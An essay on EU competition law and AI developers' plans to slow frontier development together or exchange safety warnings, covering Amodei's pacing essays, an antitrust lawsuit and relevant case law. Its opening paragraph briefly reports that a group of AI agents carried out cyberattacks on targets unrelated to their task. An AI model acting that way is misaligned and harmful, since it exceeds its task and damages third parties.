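On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so, but he did not propose that companies stop training models.

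His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the competition concerns, and Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

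Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work.

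Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Amodei addressed his request to Washington and did not mention Europe, and that the EU has been unable to grant waivers since it abolished individual exemptions. Developers could still ask the Commission for a guidance letter, but none appears to have done so.

### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want an injunction and three times their losses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). As of 3 October the court had not certified a class of subscribers for them to represent, according to *Anthropic,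 OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or minutes. They argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as a sign of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

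An exemption looks unlikely for now. Huamani quotes Republican Senator Josh Hawley as saying there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Some critics of the industry are equally hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The suit has no legal force in the EU, but a European authority looking at the same statements would also have to decide whether they amounted to an agreement.

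### One company's pause, public signals and an agreement

Article 101 applies only if at least two companies coordinate. In 2004, the Court of Justice held that Bayer had not made an agreement with its wholesalers merely by adopting a policy of limiting their supplies of the medicine Adalat. A developer that decides alone to delay a model is in a similar position.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He described Anthropic's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and proposed that legislation set limits for everyone. Neither unilateral steps nor asking lawmakers for limits is an agreement between competitors.

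Public statements are harder to classify. Suppose one of the two dairies tells a newspaper that it will stop selling raw-milk cheese until laboratories have a better test for bacteria, and the other reads this and does the same. Each may be acting only out of concern about bacteria. But if the first dairy had said it would stop only if its competitor did too, and the competitor had publicly accepted, they would have come much closer to an agreement.

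In the Horizontal Guidelines, the Commission accepts that a genuinely public announcement is generally not a concerted practice, but makes an exception where competitors use a series of announcements and replies to reach an understanding. In a 1993 judgment on wood pulp producers, the Court held that parallel behaviour alone proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. If AI developers all slowed down after the Hugging Face incident, another explanation would be that they had all learned of the same danger.

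The September statements contain little that anyone could carry out as a joint slowdown. Altman's concrete promise was about evaluators, who do not by themselves delay anything. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice. An authority would struggle to show that the companies had agreed on something none of them had defined. It would probably be more interested in the private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose content is not public. If the companies discussed how fast each would move, their public statements would not excuse those discussions.

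Amodei's November pause does not change this unless he told his competitors about it beforehand or made it conditional on their pausing too. OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can decide to do so after reading about Anthropic's delay, but the two companies would no longer be acting independently if they agreed on how long to delay.

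### Agreed limits on capacity and technical development

Under Article 101(1)(b), a promise to keep a finished model off the market would limit production, and a promise to train more slowly would limit technical development. If the developers also agreed to buy fewer chips, they would be limiting investment.

The leading case on agreements to cut capacity is about Irish beef. In the late 1990s, a study for the industry and the Irish government found that beef processors had far more capacity than they needed. The ten largest formed the Beef Industry Development Society, which planned to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. Some processors would close their plants and stay out of the Irish market for two years, and those that remained would compensate them through a levy on each animal slaughtered.

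In 2008 the Court of Justice held that this plan was a restriction by object (case C-209/07). Without the plan, each processor would have had to decide for itself whether to merge, invest or leave. The processors argued that they wanted to rescue an industry in crisis, not to harm consumers. The Court replied that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues legitimate aims, which are relevant only under what is now Article 101(3).

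The Court's main point also applies to AI developers that want to slow down together to avert a disaster. They too would be replacing separate decisions with a joint one, and their reason for doing so should be considered under the exemption. This is true even though they would not be paying anyone to leave and a short delay is not a permanent closure.

The car emissions decision of July 2021 (case AT.40178) is closer on the facts because it concerns technology. Daimler, BMW and three companies of the Volkswagen group had met for over five years to discuss AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can use more of the liquid and run cleaner. The companies coordinated the size of the tanks and how far a car could drive on one filling, and assured each other that none of them would clean the exhaust better than the law required.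 The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit on technical development, with no price fixing or sharing of markets or customers. Because it was the first, the Commission reduced the fines by 20%. AI developers are unlikely to get the same reduction, because the decision made the rule public.

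The Commission also told the carmakers that it was acceptable to standardise the AdBlue tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. AI developers can make a similar distinction between shared evaluation tools, which help each of them improve, and a shared limit on how good a model may be.

Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that protected the public, AI developers would hold back one that might endanger it. The developers would say that an agreement to make a product safer is not harmful by its nature, and so does not restrict competition by object. An authority could answer that customers also want capable models, and that Amodei promoted coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Authorities are suspicious of agreements that spare each company the commercial cost of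 its own caution.

In the 2021 *Lundbeck* judgment, on a drug maker that paid generic competitors to delay their entry, the Court held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if no one has condemned that type of agreement before. The developers would therefore have a weak argument if they also said that no authority has ever examined a safety delay in AI, so no experience shows that such delays are harmful.

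A delay tied closely to an evaluation is less likely to be classed as a restriction of competition by object than a general promise to slow down. The developers would still face a serious risk, so they would need a defence.

### The public-interest cases

One possible defence, separate from the exemption, is that the restriction follows from a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar rule that prevented lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but it did not infringe what is now Article 101 because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to the anti-doping rules under which two long-distance swimmers had received bans.

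Preventing catastrophic accidents is at least as legitimate an aim as keeping swimming races fair. But the rules in both cases came from bodies that regulated a profession or a sport, and three companies agreeing on their own release dates are not a regulator. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might be closer to one, especially if it were open to all developers and independent of its founders.

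A larger obstacle is that the Court limited the *Wouters* defence on 21 December 2023. In three judgments on football and ice skating, including the one on the European Super League, it held that the defence is not available for restrictions by object, which can be exempted only under Article 101(3). The defence would therefore not cover an agreed slowdown if it is a restriction by object, as the beef and car cases suggest. If it is a restriction by effect, the developers could still use the defence and would not have to show that protection against disaster fits the wording of Article 101(3).

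### Conduct required by a government

In *Ladbroke* (1997), a case about betting on French horse races, the Court confirmed that companies can defend themselves on the ground that a law left them no choice, but it has kept this defence narrow. If the law leaves companies any room to compete, they are responsible for how they use it. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the Court held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to restrict competition in breach of EU law. The companies escape penalties only for the period before the authority's decision becomes final against them.

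No government has required AI developers to slow down together. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies and President Donald Trump signed a White House accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and not legally binding.

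The waiver that Amodei requested would not solve the problem under EU law either. In a 1988 judgment, also on wood pulp, the Court held that Article 101 applies to foreign companies that carry out their agreement in the EU. The American producers argued that US law exempted their export association from antitrust rules. The Court saw no conflict between the two legal systems, because US law allowed the association but did not require it. Likewise, if the US government permitted developers to agree on a delay, they could still obey EU law by excluding models they sell in Europe from the agreement.

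An EU law would work better than an agreement between developers. If it required a 90-day evaluation before the release of any very capable model, developers would comply without having to agree among themselves. The AI Act contains no such waiting period, but Article 93 lets the Commission ask an individual developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A developer that holds back a model at the Commission's request does not need its competitors to promise anything.

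### Washing machines and benefits to society

Agreements that limit output can qualify for the exemption. In 1984 the Commission exempted an agreement between makers of synthetic fibres to close surplus capacity, and in 1994 it did the same for Dutch brick makers. Both groups had notified the Commission of their plans under the old system. These decisions are useful to AI developers mainly as proof that an agreed cut can meet the four conditions, since the benefits in both cases were more efficient industries rather than greater public safety.

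The most helpful precedent is a decision of 1999 on washing machines. The members of CECED, the European association of appliance makers, accounted for nearly all sales. They agreed to stop producing and importing the least energy-efficient machines, which made up about a tenth of the market. The Commission found that this restricted competition, because it took away a choice from customers and a way of competing from manufacturers. It exempted the agreement anyway:

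- The remaining machines used less electricity, and the agreement gave manufacturers a reason to improve them further.
- A buyer who paid more for an efficient machine recovered the difference through lower bills in 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they used it and what electricity cost.
- Alternatives such as information campaigns and labels would not have achieved as much.
- Manufacturers still competed on price, brand, design and technical performance.

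The Commission also estimated that the benefit to society from the avoided pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines, and wrote that this would give consumers a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. This reasoning is especially useful to AI developers because most of the people a slowdown would protect are not their customers.

Later texts are much stricter about which benefits count. In its 2014 *MasterCard* judgment, on fees in a card payment system, the Court held that benefits in a separate but connected market cannot by themselves make up for harm in the market where competition suffers, especially if the two markets have different consumers. The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines set a similar limit on collective benefits, so the Commission would probably no longer approve an agreement on the seven-to-one calculation alone, although the washing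 machine agreement would still pass because buyers saved money.

In 2013, the Dutch competition authority took a strict approach to a plan that resembles a slowdown. Electricity producers wanted to close five old coal-fired power plants early as part of a national energy agreement. The authority estimated that this would cost consumers about €75 million a year through higher prices and bring environmental benefits of about €30 million a year. It gave no value to lower carbon dioxide emissions, because other companies could have used the freed permits under the EU's emissions trading system. It concluded that the plan did not qualify for the exemption. The government later closed the plants by setting minimum efficiency standards.

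Developers outside an agreed slowdown could cancel its benefit in the same way, by releasing equally dangerous models.

Some countries have since relaxed their own rules for environmental agreements. Austria changed its competition law in 2021 so that consumers count as receiving a fair share of the benefits if an agreement contributes substantially to a climate-neutral or ecologically sustainable economy. The British competition authority announced in 2023 that it would count the benefits of climate agreements to all UK consumers. Neither rule covers AI, and a national rule cannot authorise an agreement that Article 101 prohibits.

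### A 90-day delay under the four conditions

Suppose three developers with 60% of EU sales of general-purpose models agree to test new models on simulated attacks on company networks. If a model completes more than half of the attacks, its developer gives it to outside evaluators and does not release it for 90 days. The developers continue all their other activities, including selling their existing models. Assume an authority has found that the agreement restricts competition, so they must rely on the exemption.

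**Benefits.** The 90-day wait improves a model only if evaluators find faults during it and the developer then repairs them. The three developers would need records from earlier evaluations showing how often outsiders found serious faults and how long repairs took. Under the Commission's 2004 guidelines on the exemption, they also have to show how likely and how large each benefit is. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year is a forecast by the head of an AI company, and an authority would want independent evidence.

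A delayed release also does not address one of his two main worries, that AI may improve itself. If the developer can use the unreleased model internally to build the next one, this may happen just as fast as before. The developers could extend the agreement to internal use, but they would then be limiting research as well as sales.

Whether consumers receive a fair share depends on whose benefits count. In an invented example, the three developers have 20 million customers in the EU, which has 450 million inhabitants. Each customer would gain €10 a month from the new model, so a three-month delay costs them €600 million. There is a 10% chance that the evaluators find a fault that would have cost the customers €2 billion. The delay also lowers the chance of an attack that costs Europe €1 trillion by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth €1 billion on average.

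| Who counts | Benefit from ordinary faults | Benefit from the lower risk of a large attack | Total benefit | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 million customers | €200 million | €44 million | €244 million | €600 million |
| 300 million direct and indirect users | €200 million | €667 million | €867 million | €600 million |
| All 450 million inhabitants | €200 million | €1,000 million | €1,200 million | €600 million |

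The agreement fails if only direct customers count as consumers and passes if everyone does. The developers' best legal argument is the middle row of the table, which counts indirect users as well. The Commission's definition of consumers includes them, so if a bank uses one of the models, its clients may count along with the bank. As more businesses adopt AI, nearly the whole population becomes a user, and the distinction between customers and society matters much less. But indirect users may also lose something from a delay, which the table does not include.

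The result is just as sensitive to the probability. If the delay lowers the risk of a large attack by only 0.01 percentage points, the total benefit is at most €300 million, and the agreement fails regardless of whose benefits are counted. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the risk of an event that has never happened.

**Indispensability.** The developers would have to explain why each of them cannot wait 90 days on its own. As with a binding safety test, they would argue that a cautious company loses customers, and they could cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. But Anthropic's delay in November weakens the argument, since it shows that a leading developer can slow down without a promise from the others. The developers could reply that six weeks is a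 short time, and that one company's delay is little evidence of whether the rest will follow.

Even if some agreement is necessary, these terms may go too far. If evaluators usually finish in 40 days, a fixed wait of 90 days usually keeps safe models off the market 50 days longer than the evaluation requires. The developers could instead allow release as soon as a model passes. They could also tell only the evaluators when a model reaches the threshold, because telling competitors would reveal a future product.

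**Remaining competition.** The three developers would still compete on price, on existing models and on any new model below the threshold, much as the appliance makers did. Other developers have 40% of the market. This condition seems the easiest to meet, but strong outside competition makes the others harder to meet, because the delay prevents few attacks if competitors can release equally capable models during the 90 days. The delay protects the public better if every frontier developer joins, but customers then have no other supplier for the most advanced models, where competition probably matters most.

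On these facts the agreement would be more likely to fail than to pass, mainly because of indispensability and the lack of evidence. A shorter delay that ended when the evaluators finished, supported by published data from earlier evaluations, would have a noticeably better chance.

### Is the question novel?

There is a strong case that an agreement to slow or pause AI development raises no novel question. Article 101(1)(b) mentions limits on technical development, and both the Court and the Commission have condemned agreements that impose them. The Court has also said that a good motive should be examined under Article 101(3), and the Commission's guidelines on that exemption cover uncertain benefits and benefits to wider society. On this view, developers know which rules apply and lack only the evidence to satisfy them, which a letter cannot supply. The Commission could also point out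 that its rules on sustainability standards exclude agreements that limit output.

The opposite view starts from gaps in those texts. None of them explains how a lower risk of catastrophe counts under the exemption, and at least two of the gaps concern the law itself.

In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2009), a case about the pricing of medicines, the Court held that the claimed advantage must be sufficiently likely. When a developer delays a model to avert a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand probability, whether the claim meets this test depends on how the advantage is defined. If the advantage is avoiding the disaster, it is very unlikely to occur and the claim fails at the start, but if it is the reduction in risk, it may be almost certain. The choice between these definitions is a question of law, which better data about AI would not resolve.

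The guidelines also do not explain whether customers can claim a share of a benefit when no one can predict who will receive it. The Commission's examples of collective benefits involve cleaner air and water, where an expert can estimate who gains and by how much. A large cyberattack, by contrast, might harm nearly everyone or only one country, and no one knows in advance who would benefit from preventing it.

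Each view is right about a different question. If developers asked whether they may agree to slow down, their request would fail the novelty test in point 7(a), because the general answer is clear enough. If they proposed a specific, limited delay and asked how to assess a small reduction in a very large risk, the request would have a reasonable chance of passing. They would have to concede in that request that their agreement may restrict competition. They would also first have to define pacing, because the question depends on what they intend to delay, for how long and on whose judgment.

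## Whether an AI safety request would meet the remaining conditions

A novel question about AI safety cooperation would probably pass the interest test, because frontier models matter to the economy and the Commission wants them to be safe. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because developers have to settle most of their plan before the Commission will consider it, and doing so may involve risky talks between competitors. The Commission does not appear to have explained publicly how Article 101 applies to safety cooperation between AI developers.

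### Do developers in Europe have "nobody to ask"?

Developers that want to know whether a planned agreement is lawful can ask the Commission under the 2022 notice. They can also try a national authority, as the carmakers did in Germany. After Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver in September 2026, Constantin wrote that Europe had "nobody to ask", which is true of waivers but not of guidance.

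A guidance letter would give the applicants less than a waiver would, because it only explains how the Commission interprets the law. The difference may be fairly small for Amodei's purpose, since he wanted governments to permit safety conversations between competitors and did not need governments to take part. If the Commission wrote that certain conversations do not restrict competition, the applicants could have those conversations without much fear of a Commission fine, although a customer could still sue.

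Constantin adds that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability, but developers can still rely on the ordinary rules for voluntary standards.

On 12 September, Constantin reported that nobody had asked the European Commission for clearance, and no request has become public since. Developers may still have held confidential talks with officials.

### Economic importance, investment and wider use

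The first factor in the interest test is the importance of the goods or services that the agreement concerns. For safety cooperation these are AI models, which businesses and consumers use across the EU, so almost any agreement between frontier developers would do well on this factor.

Investment is less straightforward because only investment linked to the agreement counts. AI companies are putting billions of dollars into infrastructure, as PYMNTS notes, but they can't rely on spending they would have made anyway. If a developer spends €2 billion on data centres it would have built regardless and €5 million on a secure system for exchanging warnings with competitors, it can rely only on the €5 million. Developers planning to delay a model's release could argue that the cost of training it counts too, because the agreement would postpone any revenue from it.

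An agreement among the few frontier developers is not a widespread practice, but the notice also covers practices that are likely to spread. Smaller developers might copy a system for exchanging warnings, as might companies in other fields where research can reveal a danger before a product exists. A pause that only three companies could agree on would be a weaker candidate.

All these factors help determine whether a public answer would add legal certainty. Some evidence suggests that developers want more certainty. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic has stated that clearer antitrust treatment "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The center also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. Schnabel and Crane argue in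 *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

That evidence mainly concerns American law, which the Commission cannot clarify. If fear of the Sherman Act keeps developers from cooperating, they might not go ahead even with a favourable letter. This should not defeat a request, because the interest test covers only certainty under Articles 101 and 102, but it reduces what the applicants would gain.

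### Fit with the Commission's priorities

The Commission wants safe AI. In September 2026 it joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The EU responded to the debate about slowing down by saying that AI companies must prove they comply with safety rules if they want to operate in the region, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* in The Jerusalem Post. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen warned that advanced AI can produce tools for cyberattacks within minutes or hours, and said that the Commission had already engaged with AI providers about the threat.

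Developers could cite all this in a request, but it supports some kinds of cooperation better than others. A warning about a model's hacking skills helps protect the infrastructure Virkkunen was talking about. A private agreement on binding tests fits less well with a call for mandatory ones, because the Commission may prefer to leave such requirements to lawmakers.

Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, has mostly talked about the power of large technology companies. In June, MLex (2026) reported that she had accused "mega-powerful companies" of entrenching their influence through AI. She also said that recent American moves to block access to one of Anthropic's products showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. An agreement that let a few American companies jointly decide when Europeans get a new model would fit badly with that aim. The applicants would have a better case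 if European developers could join on equal terms.

In a speech in Berlin in March, quoted by the European Commission, Ribera said that competition enforcement can complement political priorities but that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs". By June she was arguing that competition policy must be connected to wider challenges, including resilience. The two statements are compatible, but the first suggests that developers would struggle to persuade the Commission to accept less competition in return for more safety. They would have a better chance with a plan that hardly restricts competition, as the port operators' plan did.

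### Does competition make AI safer?

Ribera spoke twice about AI in the week after Amodei's essay. On 14 September she defended EU regulation as a way to quickly identify where problems with AI may arise, and warned about the concentration of economic power, according to laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026). Three days later she gave a speech on AI at Fordham University's annual competition conference in New York. In the extract the European Commission published, she said a key enforcement focus was stopping large technology companies from extending their existing dominance into AI, and she did not mention safety cooperation.

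Ribera also said competition between AI companies mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, which appears to cover the same conference. If the Commission applied that view to safety agreements, it would be sceptical of any plan that made developers compete less.

*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to prevent a competitive "race to the bottom". Both were also among the companies seeking more coordination on the pace of development.

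Which view is right probably depends on who suffers the harm. If a chatbot leaks its customers' files, the customers can switch to a safer one, so competition rewards careful developers. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the patients cannot punish the developer by switching, because they are not its customers. Competition may then reward the developer that releases first. A request would be more persuasive if it concerned harm to people other than the developer's customers and explained why customers cannot prevent it.

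According to Law360, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A request under the notice would give the Commission that kind of detail.

### Open proceedings

The *Buist* lawsuit in California does not block a request, because point 8 of the notice covers only proceedings in the EU. No EU or national competition case about safety cooperation between AI developers appears to be public. The known European cases on AI and competition concern other conduct:

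- Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, announced in June that Meta had to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. That case is about one company's treatment of its competitors.
- European regulators are looking at Nvidia's planned purchase of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*. An EU court is also due to rule in December on the review of an earlier Nvidia acquisition, which fell below the usual turnover threshold. Both matters concern mergers.

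Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU is also facing the first test of how it enforces its AI rules, over incidents at AI labs. The notice refers to "proceedings pending with the Commission" without limiting them to competition cases. Even if the phrase includes proceedings under the AI rules, proceedings about an incident would block a request only if they also concerned the agreement the developers were asking about.

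If, for example, a subscriber in the Netherlands sued in a Dutch court over the agreement described in a request, the Commission would normally stop considering the request. An opponent of the cooperation could therefore obstruct a letter by suing early. Developers also cannot be sure that no investigation is under way, because authorities do not announce every inquiry when it starts.

### Planning far enough without agreeing too much

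The Commission's refusal to consider hypothetical questions and early plans is a bigger problem. The three kinds of cooperation are not equally far along.

| Planned cooperation | Likely result under the interest test | Is the planning advanced enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about unreleased models | Good | Possibly, because developers already have a sharing agreement to build on |
| A binding safety test | Good if membership is open | Not until the founders settle membership and enforcement |
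| An agreed delay | Mixed | No, because the developers have not defined what they would delay |

*AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that leading developers had privately discussed a new safety body by mid-September. Discussions alone are unlikely to be enough to qualify for a guidance letter. But the more details competitors negotiate, the more they may reveal to each other before they have any assurance from the Commission.

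Suppose four developers are choosing a score on a hacking test above which a model must wait for outside evaluation. Three propose 50%, and the fourth insists on 60%. The others may guess that the fourth developer's next model will score between 50% and 60%, and so learn something about a future product before signing anything.

The developers could avoid this by having an independent expert propose the threshold from published results for older models. Each could then accept or reject the whole draft through its own lawyers, without explaining why. Before discussing details with one another, they could also ask Commission officials under point 13 how complete a draft must be.

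The developers should not sign the agreement while they wait for the Commission's answer, because an agreement that restricts competition by object can be unlawful even if no one has carried it out. A complete draft that they all intend to sign if the answer is favourable should be advanced enough for a guidance letter request.

### A wait of seven months

If developers had applied on 12 September 2026, the day of Amodei's essay, and waited about seven months, as the 2025 applicants did, they would get an answer around April 2027. By then the planned standards body may be operating, and a model that was secret in September may be on sale.

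Applicants can reduce this problem by asking about a procedure that does not depend on a particular model. A rule for warning others about any model that passes a certain danger level can remain accurate through several generations of models, which is probably not true of a question about next spring's release. Applicants should also tell the Commission which facts are likely to change, such as the number of developers taking part, and ask it to state how much they can change before the letter is no longer valid.

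If the Commission asked AI developers to exchange warnings after a serious attack, they could hope for an answer within days, as the drug makers got in 2020. They have little reason to expect that speed for an ordinary request.

### What the Commission could do with the information

Under point 18, the Commission can use a request against the applicants, which matters most for cooperation that has already begun. Developers have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, so an honest description of what they do now might show that one of them has already shared more than competition law allows.

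The companies cannot leave their past conduct out of the request, because the notice requires full information on every relevant point. Their lawyers would first have to review what the companies have shared. If the lawyers found a serious problem, the companies would need advice on the leniency programme before considering a guidance letter.

The Commission can discover suspicious conduct without applicants. Its report on 2025 describes combining market screening with information from market contacts to find cartels that no member has confessed to. Since September, the Commission has also been able to read the developers' public statements about pacing. A request about pacing would add an account of the private talks, which the statements lack. There would be much less to disclose in a request about a warning system that has not yet started.

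A request might also interest the plaintiffs in *Buist*, and the notice does not protect the applicant's own copy from an American court order.

### A request that the Commission could accept

The most promising subject for a request is a warning about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. The sketch below assumes that five developers want to set up a new system for such warnings.

**Applicants.** All five developers sign the request so that the Commission's promise on fines covers each of them. If the independent body that will pass on the warnings is an industry association, it signs too, because associations can also be fined. The Commission says it fined car battery makers and their trade association a total of about €72 million in December 2025 over a coordinated surcharge.

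Under the plan, a developer sends a warning when its tests show that an unreleased model can give usable help with making a pathogen, or can attack industrial control systems without human direction. The intermediary removes what the other developers do not need and passes the rest to named safety staff. The request includes the draft agreement, the reporting form and several edited versions of a realistic warning, to show how much can be removed before the warning becomes useless.

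**The questions.** The applicants ask two separate questions:

1. Does such a warning restrict competition by object if it cannot be useful without revealing that a model with the dangerous ability exists?
2. If the exchange does restrict competition, how far does Article 101(3) allow the applicants to count protection for people who do not use their models?

The first is the more important. If the Commission finds no restriction at all, it does not need to answer the second.

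**Safeguards.** The applicants offer these limits:

- The warning contains no model name, price, release date or general performance score.
- Recipients use it only to test and protect their own models, and keep it from staff who plan products.
- Each developer decides alone whether to change or delay a model, and does not tell the others.
- Any developer capable of building such a model can join on the same terms, including European and open-weight developers.
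- The intermediary records every warning and shows the record to the Commission on request.

The applicants propose a two-year time limit. The five years that the port operators received would be long for a market whose leading companies and methods may change. The letter could expire sooner if an EU law created an official channel for the same warnings.

The developers should keep any question about an agreed delay out of this request. The Commission could answer only the part on warnings, but it would still have the information about the delay. Officials might also be slower to approve warnings that seemed to be the first step towards a pause.

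The Commission could refuse even this request. It might decide that a letter does not fit its enforcement priorities, since Ribera wants to limit the power of large technology companies in AI, and Google, a likely applicant, is one of them. It might also decide that the guidelines on information exchange are already clear enough.

### Is it worth applying?

The best reason to apply is that developers may otherwise hold back a warning because their lawyers cannot rule out a large fine. A favourable letter would remove most of the fear of a Commission fine. Smaller developers, which cannot afford the same legal advice, could also learn from it what kind of warning is acceptable. Companies that describe their plan to an authority beforehand are harder to portray as a secret cartel, although openness does not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

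However, the developers would spend months on a request that might not produce a letter. A favourable letter would not prevent a damages claim in Europe or an investigation in the United States. An unfavourable letter could make companies more cautious even about sharing that is already lawful, especially if the Commission commented on matters they had not asked about. Some developers may reasonably prefer to edit their warnings heavily and rely on the existing guidelines.

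The case for applying seems stronger for warnings about unreleased models, provided that the developers talk to officials first and find nothing alarming in their past exchanges. The talks require little of the companies, which can drop the idea before submitting a full account of their plan. A request about a binding safety test could follow once the standards body has written its rules.

An agreed delay is a poor subject for a request at present. The companies would have to describe in detail a probable restriction of competition and would have little prospect of a favourable answer. Asking lawmakers to require the delay would be safer.
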